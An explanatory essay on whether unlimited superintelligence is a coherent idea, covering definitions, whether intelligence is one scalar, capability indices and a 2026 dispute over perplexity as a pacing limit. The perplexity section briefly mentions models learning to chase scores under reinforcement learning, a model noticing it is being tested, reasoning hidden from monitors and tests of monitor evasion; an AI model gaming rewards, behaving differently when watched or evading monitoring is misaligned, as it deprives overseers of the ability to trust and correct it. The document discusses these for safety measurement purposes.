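# Unlimited superintelligence: whether the idea is coherent, and what godlike descriptions of AI do to the debate

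## What is claimed when superintelligence is called unlimited

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed people in virtually all kinds of intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described such a machine. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that human-level AI, the stage before superintelligence, has gone in the past decade from far-fetched speculation to a goal of many of the largest AI organisations. Some companies now aim to go beyond human-level AI.

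People often associate the word "superintelligence" with unlimited capability, the idea that an AI could know and do everything, or at least everything that matters. An AI could greatly exceed people and still fall far short of that, so the claim that an AI exceeds people and the claim that it is unlimited need separate evidence.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has come close to asserting the bigger one. "With superintelligence, we can do anything else," Altman (2025) wrote in a January blog post called "Reflections". Anyone who wants to get from "very intelligent" to "anything" has to assume three things along the way:

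- Intelligence is one quantity, of which a system can have more or less.
- That quantity has no top.
- Enough of it gives any power.

Another of Altman's posts, "Three Observations", from February 2025, has something close to each. The intelligence of an AI model (the trained program itself), he wrote, "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", the resources being mainly computing power and data. In symbols,

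$$I \approx \log R.$$

The left-hand side only makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity. A logarithm has no maximum, and Altman added that developers can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money" and go on getting predictable gains. But in base ten, each further unit of intelligence takes ten times the total resources, so six further units take a million times as much. Altman thought the spending worthwhile because he expected the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence to grow faster than exponentially. He hoped that by 2035 everyone would have "access to unlimited genius".

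These are blog posts, and Altman qualifies them. Right after "anything else" he speaks only of tools that speed up science well beyond what people could manage alone. "Three Observations" also predicts that land, which is scarce, may become much more expensive, and that seems inconsistent with a world where people can do anything. By June 2025 Altman had added conditions that make intelligence insufficient by itself. With abundant intelligence and energy, "and good governance", he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "we can theoretically have anything else". In the same post he wrote that nobody knows how far beyond the human level AI can go.

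The three assumptions are independent. Skill at tic-tac-toe is a single quantity, but it has a maximum because perfect play exists. Someone who thinks mathematics, persuasion and engineering are separate abilities that no single number can summarize may still believe that each can increase without limit. A program that outclassed every living mathematician would have very little power if it ran on a disconnected computer and nobody read its output. Getting from "smarter than us" to "able to do anything" requires all three assumptions. The more modest claim, that AI could greatly exceed people, requires only that human ability is far from the top in most fields.

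### Definitions, from Good to Google DeepMind

The standard definitions of superintelligence are modest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with the best individual person at each activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to design even better ones and called it "the last invention that man need ever make". The phrase is about who would do the inventing and does not imply that the machine could invent anything.

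The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". "Virtually all" rules out a chess program, which beats everyone at only one thing, but allows a few exceptions. The definition does not quantify "greatly". It compares performance field by field, so it works even if no single scale of intelligence exists.

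Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI at about the human level across a broad range of work. Altman calls it "a weakly defined term". Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start, because current models already outperform people at many things.

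Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence (ASI) than Good does. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people who could use any technology might first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem, in which case no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once a large group of humans working with it does no better than the system alone. They rejected it partly because readers may conclude that people would be obsolete, when somebody would still have to direct the system towards results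 that people find worthwhile.

This bar is high but finite, at some hundreds of thousands of years of expert work. The paper places ASI on a continuum that ends in AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, and states that ASI "is neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Physics, logic and missing information would all constrain it. Knowing that limits exist does not make it easy to tell whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing, and the paper leaves that question open.

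### Three strengths of the claim

"Unlimited" conflates three claims of different strength. The weakest is that AI could be better than people, which is what the definitions above describe. A stronger claim is that for any level of ability, some possible system exceeds it. The strongest is that a single system could have no limit at all and so exceed every level.

The last two sound alike and differ in logic. Write $A(S)$ for the ability of a system $S$, and suppose for the moment that one number can capture it. "Better than any level" then reads

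$$\text{for every level } L \text{ there is a system } S \text{ with } A(S) > L,$$

while "without any limit" reads

$$\text{there is a system } S \text{ such that } A(S) > L \text{ for every level } L.$$

For every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Similarly, someone could believe that AI progress will never stop and still have no reason to think that any particular AI will be unlimited. Every system built would have some definite level of ability, and a more capable system would always be possible.

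On some tasks, even "better than any level" is impossible because performance has a maximum. In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky grades performance in a field from subhuman up to "optimal", which nothing could beat. On this account, a superintelligence is, in each cognitive field, either optimal or far better than every human. At tic-tac-toe, it could only match a competent person. Yudkowsky adds that in a real game it badly wanted to win, the system might sabotage its opponent. The rules limit what a player can achieve within the game, but not what it might do to the people and objects around the board.

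Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the writers most worried about AI, yet the same entry denies that a superintelligence would be all-knowing or able to bring about every outcome. It would be bounded, but only in the way that a supernova is finitely hot, which should comfort nobody much. The comparison is fair, because it removes a bad reason for fear (that a superintelligence could do anything) without supplying a reason for calm. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky made his career, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yet the institute's *The Problem* (2024) uses similarly limited language, describing the goal of the AI companies as a system "general enough to do anything a human can do", and the danger as AI "more capable than any human". Both phrases compare AI with people, and neither implies that it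 could do anything at all.

Public talk is looser than the careful definition, which compares a machine with people. Altman once called AGI "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase that gave Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* its headline. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the essayist O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting a "God-like" superintelligence as inevitable. These popular phrases drop the comparison with people, though a few quotations cannot show how common such talk is.

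Sometimes the word "superintelligence" also implies power. In September 2026 several employees of the AI company Anthropic warned publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to make such machines, or whether they are possible. He took "superintelligent" to describe systems "much too capable for us to control". Bostrom's definition leaves open whether people could control a superintelligence, which depends on what it has access to and what precautions they have taken. If being uncontrollable is part of the definition, evidence that AI outperforms experts in field after field would not settle whether superintelligence had arrived, and two people could disagree about that while agreeing on every test result.

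The United States government has also broadened the word's use. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. Trump had announced the change a week earlier at the United Nations, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, pointed out that the word already had a meaning and that it was unclear whether Trump intended it. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal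 agencies*. If every AI system is a "super intelligence", the term no longer implies a comparison with people, and a headline about governing superintelligence may concern an ordinary chatbot in a tax office.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. Developers train them on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Testers compare models with one another and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes a step towards a goal, receives the result, and chooses the next step.

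Intelligence, capability and power are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Intelligence* is how well a system does across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. *Capability* is what a particular system can do at a particular kind of task, with the tools and computing time it has. *Power* is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, access and time as well as intelligence.

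Intelligence, capability and power can change separately. Connecting a model to a command line makes it more capable at programming without changing the model itself. Genewein and colleagues observe that running more copies of a model does not make the individual model more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might be far more capable than one. If someone gives an agent the password to a company's bank account, its power jumps while its intelligence stays the same.

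Altman wrote in June 2025 that ChatGPT is already "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived. His reason was that hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day, so a small flaw, multiplied across all of them, could do a great deal of harm. Power in this sense depends more on reach than on intelligence, and a fairly unintelligent program could have it too if enough people used it.

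Computer security also shows the gap between capability and power. OpenAI's models have found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent achievements. These are local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone who already has some access to a machine take fuller control of it. Finding them is a capability, but using one against somebody requires access to a computer whose owner has not yet installed the repair. A benchmark score is primarily evidence about capability. Concluding that a system has general intelligence takes a further argument, and concluding that it has power takes another.

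As of December 2026, AI is far ahead of people in some kinds of work, most strikingly in research mathematics. AI systems have proved that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. They have also produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. One run produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In software, AI moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Several of these results took very large amounts of computing, and Genewein and colleagues, who list them all, still treat both AGI and ASI as lying ahead. They write that today's models have clear weaknesses in learning continually after training, in tasks that involve very long stretches of material, and in robust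 planning. With such uneven abilities, it is hard to place these models above or below human researchers on a single scale.

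## Whether many abilities can be combined into one number

Ranking every person and every AI system by intelligence would require a scalar, a single number that is higher for whoever is more intelligent. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence need one too, as does Altman's formula, in which intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that without a scalar, a graph of exponential growth would have nothing to put on its vertical axis.

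Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in 2017 that no single number measures intelligence. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he compares the usual picture of intelligence to loudness, with a small animal making a faint noise, a genius a louder one, and a superintelligence a roar. Kelly thinks this picture repeats the old ladder of nature, which put people on the top rung. Nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Biologists have many measures of particular kinds of animal thinking but none of the total. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Because intelligence has many dimensions, Kelly concluded, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". The computer scientist Ernest Davis had raised a similar objection to Bostrom's book in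 his review, "Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that combining many abilities into one number requires arbitrary choices. Someone would have to sort all intellectual work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, test the system on each, and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that keeps the total low whenever a system fails badly at something important. A system might get 3.56 from "Model X", but there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. In one of their examples, it is unclear whether vision belongs in the same total as solving word puzzles. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human brains do and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

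This is a good argument against precise scores for very different kinds of mind. But some weightings still suit a given purpose better than others, since a hospital that wants help with X-rays has good reason to ignore chess. Whether a Model Y would give a very different answer is also an empirical question. If systems that did better on one task nearly always did better on the rest, Model X and Model Y would produce almost the same ranking.

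### Rankings with and without weights

Suppose that two AI systems and a person take three tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 83 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With equal weights B is slightly ahead of A, and with the other weights A is far ahead. If $w$ is the weight on the third task, A's average is $90 - 70w$ and B's is $70 - 5w$, so B leads when $w$ is above $4/13$, or about 0.31. Equal weighting gives the third task 0.33, just above that threshold. Deciding which system is more intelligent therefore requires first deciding how much the third task matters.

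B's lead over the person is different. B's lowest score is 65 and the person never gets more than 60, so B is ahead by 5 to 10 points whatever the weights. In symbols, with $b_i$ and $p_i$ for their scores on task $i$,

$$\sum_i w_i b_i - \sum_i w_i p_i = \sum_i w_i (b_i - p_i) > 0,$$

because every difference is positive, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to one. This relation is called dominance: one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some. A does not dominate the person, and it falls behind if the third task has more than three sevenths of the weight. Dominance also survives changes in the marking. If the examiner of the third task switched to a stricter scale that kept the order of the candidates, the averages would change but B would still dominate the person.

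"Superhuman" can have a clear meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this point with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major league center fielder is still vastly better at it than the post's author, because they are far better at each of those skills. Kelly's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premise. The post adds that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, AI will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a single date.

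Kelly has another argument that does not depend on what "smarter" means. He argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions, but he expects no single AI to do everything people do better than they do it. He compares AIs to the machines of the last 200 years, which as a class outrun and outlift people, although no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. But the trade-off he describes is between a generalist and specialists. Given enough computing power, a general system could lose to the best specialised program in every field and still beat every person in every field. The record of physical machines is better evidence for Kelly, though it only covers what engineers have had reason to build.

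Bostrom's definition of superintelligence asks for a little less than dominance, since it says "virtually all domains of interest". Suppose there are 100 tasks, and a system scores 90 on 98 of them and 10 on the other two, while a person scores 60 on everything. If $v$ is the share of the weight on the two exceptions, the system's lead is

$$30(1 - v) - 50v = 30 - 80v.$$

The person comes out ahead only if $v$ is above 0.375, which means putting more than a third of the total weight on two tasks out of a hundred. Few people would find that reasonable unless those two tasks were special, so near-dominance still gives a ranking that holds under most weightings.

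The score "98 out of 100" depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If the two exceptions both involve handling objects, and someone splits them into a total of fifty kinds of handling, the same system now fails at about a third of the list. Strict dominance also depends on this division. B's 65 on the third task could be the average of 95 on one half and 35 on the other. If the person gets 60 on both halves, B no longer dominates. A commenter on the CITP post raised a similar doubt, saying that everyone knows the component skills of a center fielder and asking whether anyone understands the components of intelligence as well.

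Adding up weighted scores also assumes that strength at one task makes up for weakness at another, and in a job with many steps it often doesn't. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at 19 of the steps and 20% of the time at the other will finish about 17% of its projects. A person who succeeds 95% of the time at every step will finish about 36%. The system is worse at the job despite being better at virtually all the tasks in it, unless it can get someone else to do the step it usually fails.

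Applying "virtually all" therefore requires judging which exceptions are unimportant, and Bostrom's phrase "of interest" already implies such a judgement. This is much less demanding than assigning a weight to every ability. Two people who disagree about how to weigh mathematics against law can easily agree that an AI is superhuman if it beats everyone at both and at nearly everything else.

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence accept the argument against a single scale. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Davis's review as an example of the objection and answer the title's question "No". They also grant that abilities can plateau and that more intelligence may not always bring more power, but they deny that any of this would stop AI close to the human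 level. They point out that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, yet people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. This shows that a large gap does not require a scalar, but whether such a gap will open between AI and people depends on how much room there is above human performance in each field.

### How far abilities go together

The choice of weights matters less if results on different tasks rise and fall together. In people they do, to a considerable extent. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across a wide range of mental tests. Psychologists call the common element the *g* factor. In the simplest version, the score of person $i$ on test $j$ is

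$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the person's level on the common factor, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test reflects that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including skills that only this test needs. If the $e$ terms were tiny, one number per person would predict nearly every result. In reality they are large enough for plenty of people to be good with words and poor with shapes.

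Correlations between test scores cannot establish what *g* is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) notes that some psychologists regard it as a real, unified capacity and others as a useful statistical construct. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores would correlate in much the same way without a single general ability if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and the tests had some of these in common.

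The *g* factor also describes differences among people, and it may not carry over to other minds. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not accept this as a sign of human-level AI. In humans, skill at such puzzles may go along with a broader set of abilities, but a model can have the skill without the others. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, mixing brilliant work with errors that few people would make. On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high score on one kind of test is good evidence of whether a system has general intelligence.

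AI models could have a common factor of their own. The best-known attempt to measure one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models over many years, and single benchmarks are bad at that. A weak model and a very weak model both score 0%, and a strong model and a very strong one both score 100%. Their solution gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is an S-shaped (logistic) function of capability minus difficulty:

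$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units better should score 88%, and one four units better 98%. Two more units add less than two percentage points, so a benchmark stops being informative once models are good at it. On multiple-choice tests, scores start from the level expected from guessing rather than zero.

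The researchers estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores, which covered about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. If two models were tested on different benchmarks, they can be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. Chess ratings similarly allow comparisons between players who have never played each other.

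The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, an assumption Ho and colleagues call over-simplified. The calculation would produce a number for each model even if its abilities were unrelated, but the predicted scores would then be far off and the ranking would probably look odd to people who use the models. Ho and colleagues found the ranking plausible. This is some evidence for a common factor, but part of that factor may only reflect time. Newer models are built with more computing power and better training methods, which would make scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together, much as height and vocabulary do in children.

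The index also has limited precision. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scores OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and its successor o3 at 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5. These intervals don't overlap, so o3 clearly ranks higher. But the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, and its interval of 142.6 to 147.3 overlaps with both. Even when the benchmarks and method are fixed, some pairs of models can't be ranked with confidence.

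Someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Another widely used index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, combines nine tests under the headings of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. None of the headings is for grasping objects or responding to emotions, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel say also take intelligence. The company lists 14 older tests as "legacy", including well-known ones in mathematics and programming. The selection of tests may suit a buyer who wants a model for office work, but it is harder to defend as a measure of intelligence in general.

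A total can also hide a specific weakness. On an exam with 400 questions about text and 100 about pictures, all easy for people, a model that got 15 wrong would score 97%. If 12 of those mistakes were about pictures, the model would be right more than 99% of the time on text but only 88% of the time on pictures, which matters a lot to anyone who wants an AI to read diagrams.

One such result would not rule out a common factor, because the picture questions might be harder for every model. The case for a common factor would be weaker if other models with the same total had the opposite pattern. A score from a single try can also overstate how reliable a model is. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting a question right on each try, it will get it right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

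People who agree on every test result may still disagree about what the results mean. Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish two views, which researchers often hold without stating them. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity, present to different degrees in every intelligent system. Pluralists think that it is a collection of different abilities, each tied to its own setting, with no common measure. When larger models improve on many tasks at once, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on particular benchmarks. When a model fails at something easy, realists see an engineering problem that more data or a bigger model will fix, while pluralists see a basic mismatch between the system and the task. For an exam that mixes text and pictures, realists would report one total, and pluralists would report only the two separate scores.

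Realists also tend to treat superintelligence as the main risk and look for a general way to make AI safe, while pluralists expect a variety of threats that need separate solutions. Most researchers fall somewhere between these views, which Oldenburg and colleagues describe as the ends of a spectrum.

Their example of the desert ant shows how deeply realists and pluralists disagree. The ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. In a forest this method would fail, and landmarks would work better. A realist says that both methods are approximate solutions to one problem, finding a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that the "one problem" exists only in the observer's mind. But if every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, as pluralism suggests, then every surviving species is intelligent and the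 word explains nothing. Even realism, as Oldenburg and colleagues define it, does not say that all systems can be ranked on a single scale, because the best possible system may depend on how much time or memory is available.

Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Suppose a company's models make most of their mistakes on pictures. If those mistakes disappear as the models get generally better, without special work on images, that supports the realist reading. The pluralist reading gains support if they disappear only when developers train the models specifically on images.

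### The dispute over perplexity

The choice of a number became a practical problem in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing "pacing", which means holding back more capable AI until researchers can understand and monitor it. To agree on limits, companies need something to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

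Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The stage of training in which it learns to do this is called pretraining, and it predicts one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers then test it on text that they kept out of the training data. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

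Lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because an efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token of probability $p$. A token with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability one eighth takes three.

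Pachocki thinks that intelligence in modern AI comes mostly from this one process. He sees other techniques mainly as ways of "harnessing" what a model learned while becoming a better compressor. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also had practical reasons for using perplexity. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before they begin the next stage of training, which may be riskier. He proposed that each company adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

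OpenAI published the proposal with loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The factor could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

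In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the data but saw two obvious problems. Perplexity covers only pretraining, which he thinks is at most half the picture. It also depends on the test text and on how a developer cuts text into tokens, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. He pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although they were released almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training. He also quoted Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This is a serious problem for a safety limit based on perplexity, because a scale can rank models correctly without showing what a model at a given point will be able to do.

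Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one concerns reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Loss measures the model before that stage begins. Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 lists the results:

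| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. On Epoch AI's own version of the index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models like o1 appeared in September 2024, so the gap represents about a year's progress. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit based only on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give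 a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

The two companies' losses cannot be compared with each other because each company uses its own text and units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, and OpenAI's far more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. Comparing these figures directly would make the older model look much better.

If loss and the index are treated as two separate tests, GPT-4.5 and o3 are in the same position as systems A and B above. Each leads on one test, so their order depends on how much each test counts. The weighting doesn't affect the order of o3 and GPT-4o, because o3 leads on both.

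Kaplan's examples come from a period when developers were adding a new kind of training, and loss is a better measure when training methods change less. 机器之心 gives both loss and index scores for seven of the more recent Claude models, three of them unreleased. As loss falls from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026, the index score rises from 169.9 to 186.3. The only exception is an internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a slightly lower index score. Pachocki's measure therefore works fairly well within one company's recent line of models but badly across a change in method, which is when a safety limit is most needed.

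A further mismatch comes from the 2026 speed-up, when the trend in OpenAI's loss broke but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models may also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. A model that gets better at this can improve on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. Under this explanation, OpenAI's models have differed over time in their balance between prediction and the use of long output. The hypothesis comes from a research note that had less review than METR's usual reports. If it is right, benchmark scores depend on at least two quantities that can change separately.

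Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A developer could make its loss look worse, without weakening the finished product, by changing the last phase of pretraining or leaving the test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

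A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He compared four Claude models that went through later training together. On automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. He calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that models with lower loss carry a risk too, because they can do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor, but he expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

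Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Pachocki had also spoken of loss "and other measurements", so their positions are closer than the argument over perplexity suggests. Using several measures avoids the problem of weights as long as each has its own limit and a company stops when it reaches any one of them, though someone still has to set the limits.

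## Whether a measure of intelligence can rise without end

A measure can put AI systems in the right order without showing how far apart they are. Claims that a new model is twice as capable as the last one, or that AI is improving exponentially, are about distances and ratios. Only some types of scale can support such claims.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. Warming from 1°C to 2°C is the same increase as from 2°C to 3°C. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, since zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 35.6 and 33.8. A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is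 twice 100 kelvin.

Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure. Taking base-two logarithms turns the scores into 0, 1, 2 and 3, which keeps their order but changes exponential progress into linear progress. If the original scores form a ratio scale, so that twice the score means twice the capability, then progress is exponential. If only their order is meaningful, both descriptions are equally valid, and the question of whether progress is exponential has no answer.

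Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this is true of every current measure of AI. He points out that any measurement involves two steps, from the score to the skill the test exercises and from that skill to what people care about. Both steps need to be only roughly right to give a ranking, but they must be nearly exact to give distances and ratios. They are nearly exact in sprinting, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. A pupil who gets six out of ten mathematics questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but because the steps are too inexact for ratios here, it would be absurd to call that pupil 50% better.

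### Benchmark scores and chess ratings

The percentage of correct answers on a benchmark is a ratio scale, since 20% is twice 10%, but treating it as a scale of ability is misleading. Scores cannot go above 100%, so progress on a benchmark must slow down near the top, however quickly the models are improving.

The same gain in points can also vary widely in value. Lewis suggests that nearly all of an autopilot's value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, because anything less reliable is useless. For a system that attempts scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally could matter more than all later gains.

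Games have a better measure. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating $S$ and predicts the score of player A against player B as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_B - S_A)/400}}.$$

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An Elo rating $S$ is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, $10^{S/400}$, which statisticians call Bradley–Terry strength. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, so strength measures those odds on a ratio scale.

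In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains a common confusion. Some researchers describe progress in computer chess as merely linear because Elo ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate. They could equally well call the same progress exponential, because the odds of beating a fixed opponent have multiplied.

Elo works because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning, but even there it has limits. Chess has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists and nobody can improve on it. If a perfect player faces an opponent who draws one game in fifty and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 99%, which the formula converts into a lead of about 798 points. Against an opponent who loses every game, the formula gives an infinite lead, even though the perfect player is playing no better than before.

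Something like this has already happened in chess. Lewis notes that the best programs would not lose to a human in millions of games, but people hesitate to call them millions of times better. Much of their advantage comes from not making clear mistakes. They draw against one another so often that tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions to find out which is stronger.

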